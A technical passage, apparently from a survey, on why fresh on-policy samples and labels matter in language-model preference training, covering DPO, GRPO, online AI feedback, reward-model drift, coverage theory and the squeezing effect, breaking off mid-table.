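The limit also depends on the update rule. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) studies training in which one set of machines generates responses while another updates the model, so the samples are always somewhat old. REINFORCE and GRPO reweight each old response by how much its probability has changed since the model wrote it. When the samples are very old, a few responses receive very large weights and dominate the update. The paper's method reduces the step size when this happens and changes the baseline against which rewards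 are measured. With these changes, training remained stable with samples up to 128 steps old.

Other papers report similar tolerance of older data using different methods. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) describes an off-policy method that equalled or beat GRPO on competition maths and programming. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a method without the reweighting kept the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base between 46.3% and 46.6% as the interval between refreshes grew from 8 to 128 updates. These methods learn from rewards that a program can check, not from preference pairs, and their samples still come from fairly recent copies of the model. Within these limits, a better update rule can partly substitute for fresher data.

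## Do the labels have to follow the model as well?

A label that marks a maths answer as correct stays accurate however much the model changes, but other labels can go out of date in two ways. First, a response that used to be better than the model's typical output may now be worse, so labelling it "good" would train the model in the wrong direction. Second, the model may begin to write responses unlike any in the labelled data, and someone has to compare these new responses before the model can learn from them.

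### Measuring a response against the model's average

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, defines good and bad relative to what the model currently writes. If the $G$ responses in a group have scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. PPO usually trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the average score. GRPO instead estimates the average from the scores of a group of responses to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question.

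Suppose a model writes eight responses with scores of 9, 7, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 2.4. The table compares GRPO with DPO on a pair where the 9 is the chosen response and the 7 is the rejected one.

| Score | GRPO advantage | Direction under GRPO | Direction under the DPO pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +2.04 | Up | Up |
| 7 | +1.22 | Up | Down |
| 4 | 0 | None | Not in the pair |
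| 3 | −0.41 | Down | Not in the pair |
| 2 | −0.82 | Down | Not in the pair |

The response that scored 7 is much better than the model's usual output, but training on the pair label makes it less likely. Training on the advantage label makes it more likely. The advantage label would change sign once the model's average score had passed 7, whereas the pair label stays the same throughout training.

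With a group of two responses, GRPO gives the same directions as DPO. If they score 9 and 7, the mean is 8 and the advantages are +1 and −1. In effect, the standard for a pair label is the midpoint of the two scores. If both responses come from the current policy, this midpoint is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the policy's average score. If both come from a much stronger model, the midpoint is usually above that average, and training keeps pushing down responses that are better than the policy's own. Sampling from the current policy therefore corrects the standard as well as the responses, and experiments that switch to fresh samples usually change both at once.

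Lowering the probability of the 7 is not always a mistake, though. The ideal policy in DPO's derivation makes a response more probable than the reference model does only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$, which lies between the reference model's average score and its best score. If the eight responses are equally probable under the reference and β = 2, this threshold is 5.8, and the 7 should become about 1.8 times as probable. If β = 1, the threshold is just above 7, and the 7 should become slightly less probable. With a much smaller β, nearly all the probability should go to the 9. The pair label gives the correct final ordering of the two responses, but it has no information about the model's current probabilities, and early in training the probability taken from the 7 may go to the 2s and 3s.

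A pair label also discards the size of the difference, since scores of 9 and 7 produce the same label as scores of 9 and 1. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, asked an AI judge for scores instead of choices. The scores agreed with human judgements more often than the choices did, and a model trained on them outperformed one trained on online AI preferences. GRPO keeps only part of this information because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so two responses scoring 4.1 and 4.0 get the same advantages as two scoring 9 and 7.

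Pair labels are much easier to collect than scores. Two people who disagree about whether an answer deserves a 6 or an 8 may still agree that another answer is better. A pair also needs only two responses, which can come from any source. GRPO needs fresh samples from the policy, usually many of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this is because the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others in its group.

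### Online AI feedback

The other way to keep labels current is to have a judge compare each new pair as the model writes it. People are too slow and expensive for this, so Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used a language model as the judge. Their method was an early form of online DPO, and each training step works as follows:

1. Sample two responses to a prompt from the current policy.
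2. Ask the judge which is better, once in each order, and average the results, because judges can favour whichever response comes first.
3. Label the preferred response as chosen and the other as rejected.
4. Update the policy with DPO, IPO or a similar loss, treating the responses and the label as fixed.

The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The offline policies trained on existing human-labeled datasets. On summarization, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising.

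Human raters then compared the best online and offline versions, scoring each response from 1 to 5. SLiC, the third loss in the table, is zero once the chosen response leads the rejected one by a set margin.

| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Quality, online | Quality, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
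| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Summarization, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Summarization, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

In a four-way comparison on summarization, raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, and two reinforcement learning methods with fixed reward models 6% and 3%. The rest were ties. Online DPO wrote longer responses, which raters often favour, but they also scored higher than the other methods' responses of the same length.

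These differences are large, but the online and offline policies differed in their labeller as well as their responses, and the size of the judge mattered a great deal. When Guo and colleagues replaced PaLM 2-L with a judge of the policy's own size, online DPO won only 36% of automatic comparisons with offline DPO on summarization. It won 47% with a medium-sized judge and 82% with the large one. Human raters saw a smaller gap with the smallest judge, scoring online DPO 3.41 for quality and offline DPO 3.46. So, at least on this task, fresh responses labelled by a weak judge were no better than old responses labelled by humans. On helpfulness, a medium-sized online policy beat offline DPO in 59% of comparisons when trained with the smallest judge and in 89% when trained with the large one.

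A language-model judge is also easy to redirect. When the researchers asked it to prefer short or very short helpful answers, the policy's average response length fell from about 120 tokens to about 90 and 40, respectively. But the policy will learn the judge's unwanted preferences just as readily.

### How a reward model becomes unreliable

Most online training scores new responses with a fixed reward model instead of a large judge, because a reward model takes less compute to run. But the reward model was trained only on older responses, usually those of the SFT model.

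Suppose people like longer answers up to about 200 words and dislike padding beyond that. If the SFT model writes answers of 50 to 150 words, the longer answer in a pair will usually win. A simple reward model may learn that longer is always better, which is accurate for the responses it was fitted to. The policy then learns to write longer answers. When its answers reach 400 words, their scores are still rising, but people like them less and less. More comparisons of short answers would not help, because the reward model already ranks those well.

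*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes this argument more generally. A reward model can't match human judgement everywhere, so fitting it means finding the parameters with the lowest average error on a particular distribution of responses. Once the policy changes, different parameters would usually fit its responses better. Training can therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons from the SFT model and unlimited reinforcement learning. The KL penalty reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Tang and colleagues measured this kind of decline in their own proxy models.

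Guo and colleagues found a related gap in practice when they ran online DPO with a fixed reward model fitted to PaLM 2-L's labels. It won fewer than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with PaLM 2-L judging every new pair. They attribute this to the reward model failing to keep up with the policy. But the reward model only approximated PaLM 2-L, so it may have been a poorer judge from the start, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

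### Collecting new comparisons in rounds

The most direct remedy is to train the policy for a while, ask people to compare its new responses, refit the reward model on those comparisons and repeat. The reward model then learns from the kind of responses it now has to score. Continuous human labelling would be impractical, since Guo and colleagues needed about 256,000 samples before the model's behaviour changed visibly. Working in rounds requires far fewer labels, but the reward model can become unreliable again before the next round. People may also find the comparisons harder as the responses improve, which makes the new labels noisier.

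A reward model trained only on recent responses can stop detecting the flaws in earlier ones, and the policy might then return to old mistakes. To guard against this, *DeepSeekMath* uses an iterative version of GRPO that keeps training the reward model on new samples from the policy mixed with 10% of older data. Each round also replaces the reference policy with the current one. *DeepSeekMath* avoided the cost of human comparisons by labeling the reward model's data through answer checking, but that method works only for tasks with checkable answers.

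For other tasks, developers can save expert judgements for the cases where they help most. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) studies this with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing plans for alignment research experiments. Haiku 4.5 also serves as the proxy reward model, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stands in for the scarce expert and gives the proxy written feedback. The policy trains on many proxy scores, while the proxy learns from a limited number of expert judgements. This still leaves gaps in the feedback that can be exploited, because the expert never sees most of the responses.

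### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues try to correct the reward model without any new labels. They refit it to the original comparisons but give more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce:

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

If each response in a pair has become ten times as probable, the pair counts 100 times as much. The formula leaves out the chance that people prefer one response to the other, because that chance doesn't depend on which model wrote them. In the length example, the method would give more weight to the few comparisons between unusually long answers, from which the reward model could learn that padding is bad.

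The researchers refitted the reward model once or twice during training and judged the results mainly with a larger "gold" reward model. On summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the average win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% with refitting. The gain on a chatbot task with Qwen 2.5 was smaller, from 66.1% to 69.5%. Refitting also helped when GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgements: the win rate on summarization rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

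However, much of this improvement may come from another part of the method, which makes the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty after each stage. In a separate single-run test, PPO reached 59.6%, and changing only the reference raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one refitting and 71.7% with two. The corrected reward model seems to have helped, but less than the main comparison suggests.

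The weights were also very mild. Raw weights vary so much that a few pairs would dominate, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. With this exponent, a pair that has become a billion times as probable counts only about 2% more. This keeps training stable but gives up most of the theoretical correction. Even exact weights could only change how much each existing comparison counts, so they couldn't teach the reward model about long answers if the dataset contained none. The method also requires the probability of each response under the model that wrote it, so it doesn't suit public datasets that mix responses from many sources.

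### Letting the model judge itself

A model can also label its own responses, and *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) describes several ways to do this. Self-rewarding language models score their own responses and then train on them with iterative DPO, while Self-JUDGE first fine-tunes the model to be a better judge. In these methods the model writes its judgments as text, so they do not rely on DPO's implicit reward, which Tang and colleagues found unreliable for judging a policy's own samples.

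Self-judging needs no second model, and the judge changes along with the policy. It can work because judging a response is often easier than writing a good one. But an up-to-date judge can still be inaccurate. A model that has learned a false claim may both generate it and rate it highly, and training then makes the model more likely to repeat it. If the model overrates its own style, training strengthens that style too. An outside judge also makes errors, but they are less likely to match the policy's.

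Guo and colleagues consider self-judging promising but point out that it ties the judge to the policy's size, which their summarization results suggest could be a drawback. A policy trained with a judge of its own size won 82% of comparisons against the SFT model but had no advantage over one trained offline. That judge was a separate model, so the result is only indirect evidence about self-judging.

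### The cost of fresh labels

In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) objects that on-policy DPO needs a strong judge to label responses during training, which in practice brings back the reward model that DPO was meant to remove.

The objection about cost is correct. Developers can reuse an offline dataset for many models, but labels from an online run are mostly useful only for that run. Judging 256,000 pairs in both orders takes more than 500,000 calls to the judge, and the policy also has to generate all the responses.

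The judge need not be a newly trained reward model. Guo and colleagues used an existing language model with a prompt, and a simple program can check many maths answers. Online DPO also avoids the extra network that PPO uses to predict average scores. Offline DPO depends on a judge too, since someone had to label the dataset, but online DPO needs a judge that is still available once the model has started to change. The extra work may be worthwhile for a developer with a strong judge, while a developer with only a weak one may do better with good human labels on older responses.

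As an alternative, Ren suggests fine-tuning the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before running offline DPO. This makes the rejected responses more typical of the model without requiring new labels, but Ren warns that it can also teach the model any harmful content they contain. The labels also stay the same, so if both responses were better than the model's own, DPO would still lower the probability of the rejected one.

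## Why should the source of the responses matter in theory?

In an idealized setting, the source of the responses does not affect the policy that DPO should learn. Suppose that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data are unlimited and include comparisons of every possible response, the policy can represent any distribution, and training finds the exact minimum of the loss. The ideal policy from the DPO derivation then minimizes the loss whatever distribution the responses came from. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) starts from this standard result.

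To see why, take one pair in which the first response wins with true probability $p$, and let $q$ be the probability implied by the policy's implicit rewards. The average loss on this pair is

$$-\,p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. The ideal policy gives $q = p$ for every pair at once. A different sampling distribution changes how much each pair counts, but the loss on every pair is already as low as it can go, so the minimum stays where it is.

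For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 1. The ideal policy gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. This policy is the optimum whether all three pairs appear equally often or 98% of the comparisons are between the best response and the middle one.

Real training violates all of these assumptions to some extent. For instance, if preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the sampling distribution can change the optimum, as it does for IPO. The other assumptions fail in different ways, which gives different reasons for the source to matter.

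### Responses that nobody compares

If the dataset compares only the best response with the middle one, the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, which should be about 2.7 to 1. The loss doesn't constrain the probability of the worst response. All three policies in the table fit the data perfectly.

| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal policy | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.58 |
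| Policy with 99% on the worst response | 0.0073 | 0.0027 | 0.990 | 0.02 |
| Gradient descent from the reference | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 1.20 |

More generally, Kim, Bai and colleagues show that the loss doesn't change if the probabilities of all the sampled responses shrink by a common factor and the remaining probability is distributed over the unsampled ones in any way.

The last row of the table shows what training would do if each response had its own parameter. Each update raises the parameter of the best response, lowers that of the middle response by the same amount and doesn't change that of the worst response. The worst response wrongly ends up more likely than the middle one, but its probability stays far below 99%. So the coverage of the data determines which policies fit the data equally well, and the learning dynamics determine which of those policies training reaches. In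 a language model, the responses share parameters, so an update also changes the probabilities of responses that nobody compared, in ways the loss doesn't control.

### How much coverage each method needs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, worked out how much coverage offline and online methods need. They assume that the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

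$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

for every policy π, prompt and response. If π can be any policy at all, the reference must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. For a language model this makes the constant enormous, since a single response with probability $10^{-60}$ pushes it to at least $10^{60}$.

A weaker condition, local coverage, applies the same bound only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. Its constant, $C_{\text{loc}}$, is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$ and can be much smaller.

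Let ε be the mean squared error of the learned rewards on the reference policy's responses. Song and colleagues prove that the KL-penalized objective falls short of its best possible value by at most order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ under offline DPO and order $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ under RLHF with a separate reward model.

RLHF needs only local coverage because its training objective keeps the policy near the reference. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, no policy can beat the reference's average score by more than $2R$. A policy whose KL divergence from the reference exceeds $2R/\beta$ would therefore do worse on this objective than the reference itself, because the KL penalty would be larger than any possible gain in reward. DPO has no such limit, because its implicit rewards can be arbitrarily large on responses outside the dataset.

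Song and colleagues use an example with three responses to show that DPO needs global coverage. The reference model generates only two of them. If β = 0.1 and DPO's implicit rewards for those two are each too low by just 0.01, their probabilities are about 9.5% below the ideal values, and the missing probability goes to the third response. Since the reference model never generates that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

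An actual language model gives every response some probability, so the damage would be finite, but it could still be large. If the third response had a probability of $10^{-60}$ under the reference, giving it 9.5% would incur a penalty of about 1.3 units of reward. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) also objects that the proof shows only that such a policy fits the data almost perfectly, not that DPO would ever produce it.

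The direction of the KL divergence explains how fresh samples could help. Measuring the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, requires samples from the trained policy, while a fixed dataset of the reference's responses is enough to measure the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. In the example, the lost 9.5% goes to a response the reference never produces, which makes the reverse divergence infinite but adds only 0.1 to the forward divergence. DPO is derived from an objective with the reverse divergence, but its loss uses log-ratios only for responses in the dataset, so it can also miss this shift in probability.

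Song and colleagues tested a remedy called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It trains on fixed preference pairs with the DPO loss, but it also samples responses from the current policy and uses them to penalize the reverse divergence. The method requires neither labels for these samples nor a reward model. The table gives win rates on summarization, judged by GPT-4, and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval for the chat model.

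| Model and task | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL divergence, DPO | KL divergence, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, summarization | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summarization | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chat | 28.4% | 30.7% | – | – |

The fresh samples had no labels, so they could only help control where the policy's probability went, not teach it which responses are better. This result supports both sides of the dispute, because fresh samples helped, but they did so by limiting a side effect of the update.

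HyPO's win rates on summarization were still lower than PPO's. Coverage can't be the whole explanation in any case, since Tang and colleagues found that shuffling the same responses removed most of the online advantage.

### Coverage that improves during training

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed, but the policy that writes the responses changes during online training. In a 2026 paper about on-policy preference learning, Kim and colleagues show that this can produce a virtuous circle, which they call the coverage improvement principle. A better policy writes responses more like those of the ideal policy. Comparing these responses reveals more about the policy's remaining errors, and training on the comparisons produces a still better policy.

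Their proof uses a simplified policy:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{\theta^\top \phi(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numerical features of the response, and θ contains a weight for each feature. Training starts at θ = 0, and the ideal weights are at most a distance $R$ away.

In this model, a comparison is informative only about features on which the two responses differ. If nearly all the sampled responses have the same length, we can learn little from the comparisons about how much people care about length. Kim and colleagues therefore measure coverage by how much the features vary. If the responses are sampled from a policy at distance $r$ from the ideal weights, the ideal policy's responses can vary at most $C(r)$ times as much in any combination of features. $C(r)$ equals 1 when the two policies coincide and can grow as fast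 as $e^{2r}$.

If a round uses $n$ new comparisons, the bound on the distance after round $k+1$ is roughly

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{A\, C(r_k)}{n}$$

where $A$ collects the terms that don't depend on coverage. Suppose that $C(r) = e^{2r}$, $A/n = 0.01$ and the initial distance is 3. Over five rounds, the bound falls to 2.0, 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11. If the initial policy had written all five batches, coverage would have stayed at its initial value of about 400, and the same formula would give a distance of 0.90.

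To reduce the error to ε, any offline method needs on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)$, spread over about $\log(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds. Poor initial coverage therefore multiplies the total number of comparisons needed for offline training, while in on-policy training it adds comparisons mostly in the early rounds.

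These results assume Bradley-Terry preferences, accurate labels, bounded rewards, large batches and an ideal policy that the simplified model can represent. The ideal policy's responses must also vary along every feature, and coverage must improve in a fairly regular way as the trained policy approaches the ideal one. Both methods need about $C(R)$ comparisons before they can learn much, so on-policy training still needs many comparisons when the initial policy almost never writes good responses.

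The theory also doesn't require the responses to come from the current policy. If another model wrote a fixed dataset, the offline bound depends on that model's coverage instead of the initial policy's, so an outside source can be better if it covers the ideal policy well. Kim and colleagues design a sampler that draws half its responses from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen to make the comparisons as informative as possible. Training with this sampler converges in two rounds, however poor the initial coverage was. The sampler is impractical for language models because it requires a calculation over every possible response, but it shows that in this theory, how informative the comparisons are matters more than the source of the responses.

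The paper, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also reports experiments with ordinary language models. In summarization, a Pythia model trained with five rounds of on-policy DPO kept improving. The off-policy version, trained with five passes over the first round's data and labelled by the same reward model, stopped improving early and then got worse. In chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 32.0%. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%, while three on-policy rounds raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%.

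The principle predicts this pattern, but the on-policy versions were also trained on several times as many distinct labelled pairs. A fairer test would train the off-policy version on an equally large set of new pairs from the initial policy. Win rates also don't measure whether coverage improved, so other explanations of the online advantage fit these results about as well.

### When the policy cannot fit every preference

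The source of the responses can matter even when the data are unlimited and cover every response well. Real policies have a limited number of parameters, so they can't represent every distribution over responses. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds the best compromise among the reward functions that the policy can express, weighting each pair by how often it appears. These weights make no difference if the policy can express the true rewards, but they can determine the result if it can't.

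In their example, a prompt has three responses with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the reference policy is uniform. The policy has a single parameter, θ, which sets the three probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(\text{best}) = \frac{e^{-\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi_\theta(\text{middle}) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi_\theta(\text{worst}) = \frac{1}{Z}$$

where $Z = e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta} + 1$. Raising θ makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely, so the policy cannot raise both relative to the worst response.

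The middle response's reward is one unit higher than the worst's. With β = 1, the policy fits this difference exactly at θ = 1. It fits the difference between the best and middle responses at θ = −0.5, and the difference between the best and worst at θ = −2. No single θ fits all three differences, so the value that training reaches depends on the mix of comparisons in the data.

| Comparisons in the dataset | θ | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
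|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| Middle against worst | 1 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 1.85 |
| Best against middle | −0.5 | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 2.20 |
| Best against worst | −2 | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 2.75 |
| All three pairs equally | −0.43 | 0.481 | 0.205 | 0.314 | 2.17 |

When most comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, DPO makes the best response the least likely of the three, and the average reward falls below that of the reference policy. Neither noise nor gradient descent causes this, since all the labels are accurate and training finds the exact minimum. If the same policy were trained with an accurate reward model, it would best balance reward against the KL penalty at θ ≈ −1, with an average reward of 2.42.

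The uniform reference satisfies global coverage with a constant of only 3, so coverage alone does not make DPO safe. The guarantee from Song and colleagues doesn't apply here because it assumes that the implicit rewards are accurate on the reference's responses, and this policy can't represent accurate rewards.

On-policy sampling helps in this example because a uniform policy produces all three pairs equally often. But suppose the reference policy generates the best response only 1% of the time and the other two equally often. Then about 96% of the pairs of different responses sampled from it compare the middle response with the worst, and DPO still moves θ in the wrong direction. On-policy sampling protects against this failure only if the policy generates the best response often enough.

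Gopalan and colleagues propose a corrected loss, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable term to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. They restrict these terms so that, for small changes to the policy, the terms account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a fixed dataset, UltraFeedback, and tested it on MMLU-Pro's exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

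The improvement shows that a different loss can give much better results with the same responses. It is weaker evidence that limited capacity caused DPO's poor result, since the extra terms may help for other reasons. A model with billions of parameters can also usually fit all the pairs in a dataset of this size. Limited capacity is more likely to affect how the model generalizes to other responses, which the three-response example doesn't represent.

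### Fresh samples without new information

If the online labels come from a reward model fitted to the original comparisons, fresh samples add no information about what people prefer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) bases this argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot create new information. The argument does not apply when the labels come from a stronger outside judge or a program that checks maths answers, which add new information.

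Swamy and colleagues also prove that online and offline training give the same policy if policies and reward models can express the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. This holds even with few comparisons and poor coverage. But in their summarization experiments with Pythia models, online training did better, although both methods used the DPO loss and the same SFT model and hyperparameters. For the online version, they sampled 25 responses to each prompt and paired those that the reward model ranked highest and lowest.

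A round of online training with no new human labels even improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO. The reward model had learned something from the comparisons that the offline policy had not, although both started from the same SFT model and trained on the same pairs.

Adding more prompts nearly tripled the amount of online training data but hardly changed the win rate, so the number of samples probably doesn't explain online training's advantage. When GPT-4o's comparisons of the SFT model's own responses replaced the varied human comparisons, online training starting from the SFT model did only about as well as offline DPO, as one would expect if both were learning from the same kind of responses. But a round of online training after offline DPO still helped.

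Their preferred explanation is a generation-verification gap, meaning that it is easier to recognize a good response than to write one. Checking a path through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding the path requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Similarly, a reward model scores a finished response, while a policy must choose every token based on the response it is likely to lead to.

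On this view, offline training has to search all possible policies for one that fits the comparisons. Online training first finds a simple reward model that fits them, and then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. This restriction makes better use of the information in the labels, without adding any.

Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards and were better at picking the best of several new responses. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked responses about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple.

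Swamy and colleagues then tried to remove the gap in two ways, and the online advantage almost disappeared both times:

- **Shorter responses.** They asked for two-word summaries, which should be nearly as easy to write as to judge. Online training on top of offline DPO improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most.
- **A more complicated reward.** They scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human-written summary in the same order. A perfect judge would need to know that summary, and a policy that knew it could simply copy it out. Online training gave no improvement over offline DPO.

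These are good tests because the hypothesis predicted the results in advance, but the results also fit other explanations. Possible two-word summaries are much easier to cover than possible paragraphs, so coverage should matter less when summaries are that short. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been a poor labeller because it had no access to the human summaries for new prompts.

The hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with the replay experiment by Tang and colleagues, because shuffling should not have removed the benefit of an easily learned judge. The generation-verification gap explains why a reward model can be worth training, but not why the policy benefits from the reward model's labels mainly when the responses are recent.

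### Do unfamiliar responses give no gradient?

One common argument against off-policy data is that DPO can't learn from a chosen response that the reference policy would almost never write. Zhang and colleagues make this argument in *P²-DPO*, reasoning that as the response's probability under the reference approaches zero, its implicit reward goes to infinity, so the pair's weight in the DPO gradient goes to zero.

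The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so it is a mistake to let the reference's probability shrink while the policy's stays the same. If one probability is $10^{-60}$, the other is too, so their ratio is 1 and the pair has the usual starting weight of one half. The rest of the gradient does not disappear either. If each response has its own parameter, the upward push on a response's log-probability is strongest when the response's probability is close to zero.

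The weight does shrink later, as the chosen response becomes more likely than under the reference. Suppose training raises its probability from $10^{-60}$ to $10^{-10}$ and leaves the rejected response unchanged. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to about 0.00001, so the pair has almost no further effect, although the model would still hardly ever write the chosen response. This is the intended effect of the KL penalty. Under the ideal policy with β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 3 multiplies the odds of a response by about $10^{13}$, so a response that started at $10^{-60}$ would still be far too rare to appear in practice.

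The argument is correct in two cases. If the reference gives a response a probability of exactly zero, the ideal policy does too, though a language model's output layer normally gives every token some probability. The weight can also be small from the start if the policy is not a copy of the reference, which happens when developers fine-tune the policy on the chosen responses but keep the older model as the reference.

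Neither case normally applies to DPO. If off-policy pairs cause problems early in training, the problems must therefore come from the two gradient terms that the weight multiplies, and from how raising the probability of one response and lowering that of another changes the probabilities of all other responses.

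## What happens when training pushes down an unlikely response?

When DPO pushes down a response that the model would almost never write, that response has very little probability to lose, so most of the effect falls on other responses. The most likely one gains probability and the rest usually lose it, even though none of them were labelled. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* and proposed it as a reason why off-policy DPO does worse than on-policy DPO. Ren's thesis develops the argument further.

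### How one update changes other responses

A language model chooses each token with a softmax. It computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the model takes one gradient step on a training example $u$. Ren and Sutherland ask how this changes the log-probabilities at some other example $o$, and they split the answer into three factors:

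$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid o) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(o)\; \mathcal{K}(o,u)\; \mathcal{G}(u)$$

Here η is the learning rate, and the approximation holds for small steps. The factors are easiest to read from right to left.

$\mathcal{G}(u)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at the training example. It sets the direction and strength of the update. In supervised fine-tuning it equals $p - e_y$, where $p$ is the vector of current token probabilities and $e_y$ is a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. A gradient descent step raises the logit of the correct token and lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's probability.

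$\mathcal{K}(o,u)$ measures how strongly training on one example affects the model's prediction for the other. It is the product of the model's gradients at the two examples, and it is large when the two predictions depend on the parameters in similar ways. Ren and Sutherland illustrate it with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of 9s, which look similar, but hardly changes the predictions for digits that look different.

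$\mathcal{A}(o)$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It equals $I - \mathbf{1}p^\top$, which subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from the change in each logit. Because probabilities must sum to one, raising a token's logit increases its probability only if the logit rises by more than this average.

In a language model, the push adds up over all the tokens of the training response. The similarity depends on the text before each token as well as on the prompt, so the formula can describe how training on one answer changes the probability of another answer to the same question. DPO trains on two responses at once, which gives two terms with opposite signs:

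$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid o) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(o)\,\big[\mathcal{K}(o,u^+)\,\mathcal{G}(u^+) - \mathcal{K}(o,u^-)\,\mathcal{G}(u^-)\big]$$

Each $\mathcal{G}$ is now $p - e_y$ multiplied by β and by the weight from the DPO gradient. The subtracted term inside the bracket is the negative gradient. The analysis also assumes that the relative similarities between examples stay fairly stable during training, which Ren and Sutherland checked for both the digits and the language models.

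### The squeezing effect in a single softmax

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, and training pushes one down without directly pushing any other up. A push of unit size adds $p - e_y$ to the logits, so the rejected response's logit falls by one minus its probability, and every other response's logit rises by that response's probability.

| Response | Probability before | Logit change, push on the rare response | Probability after | Logit change, push on the favourite | Probability after |
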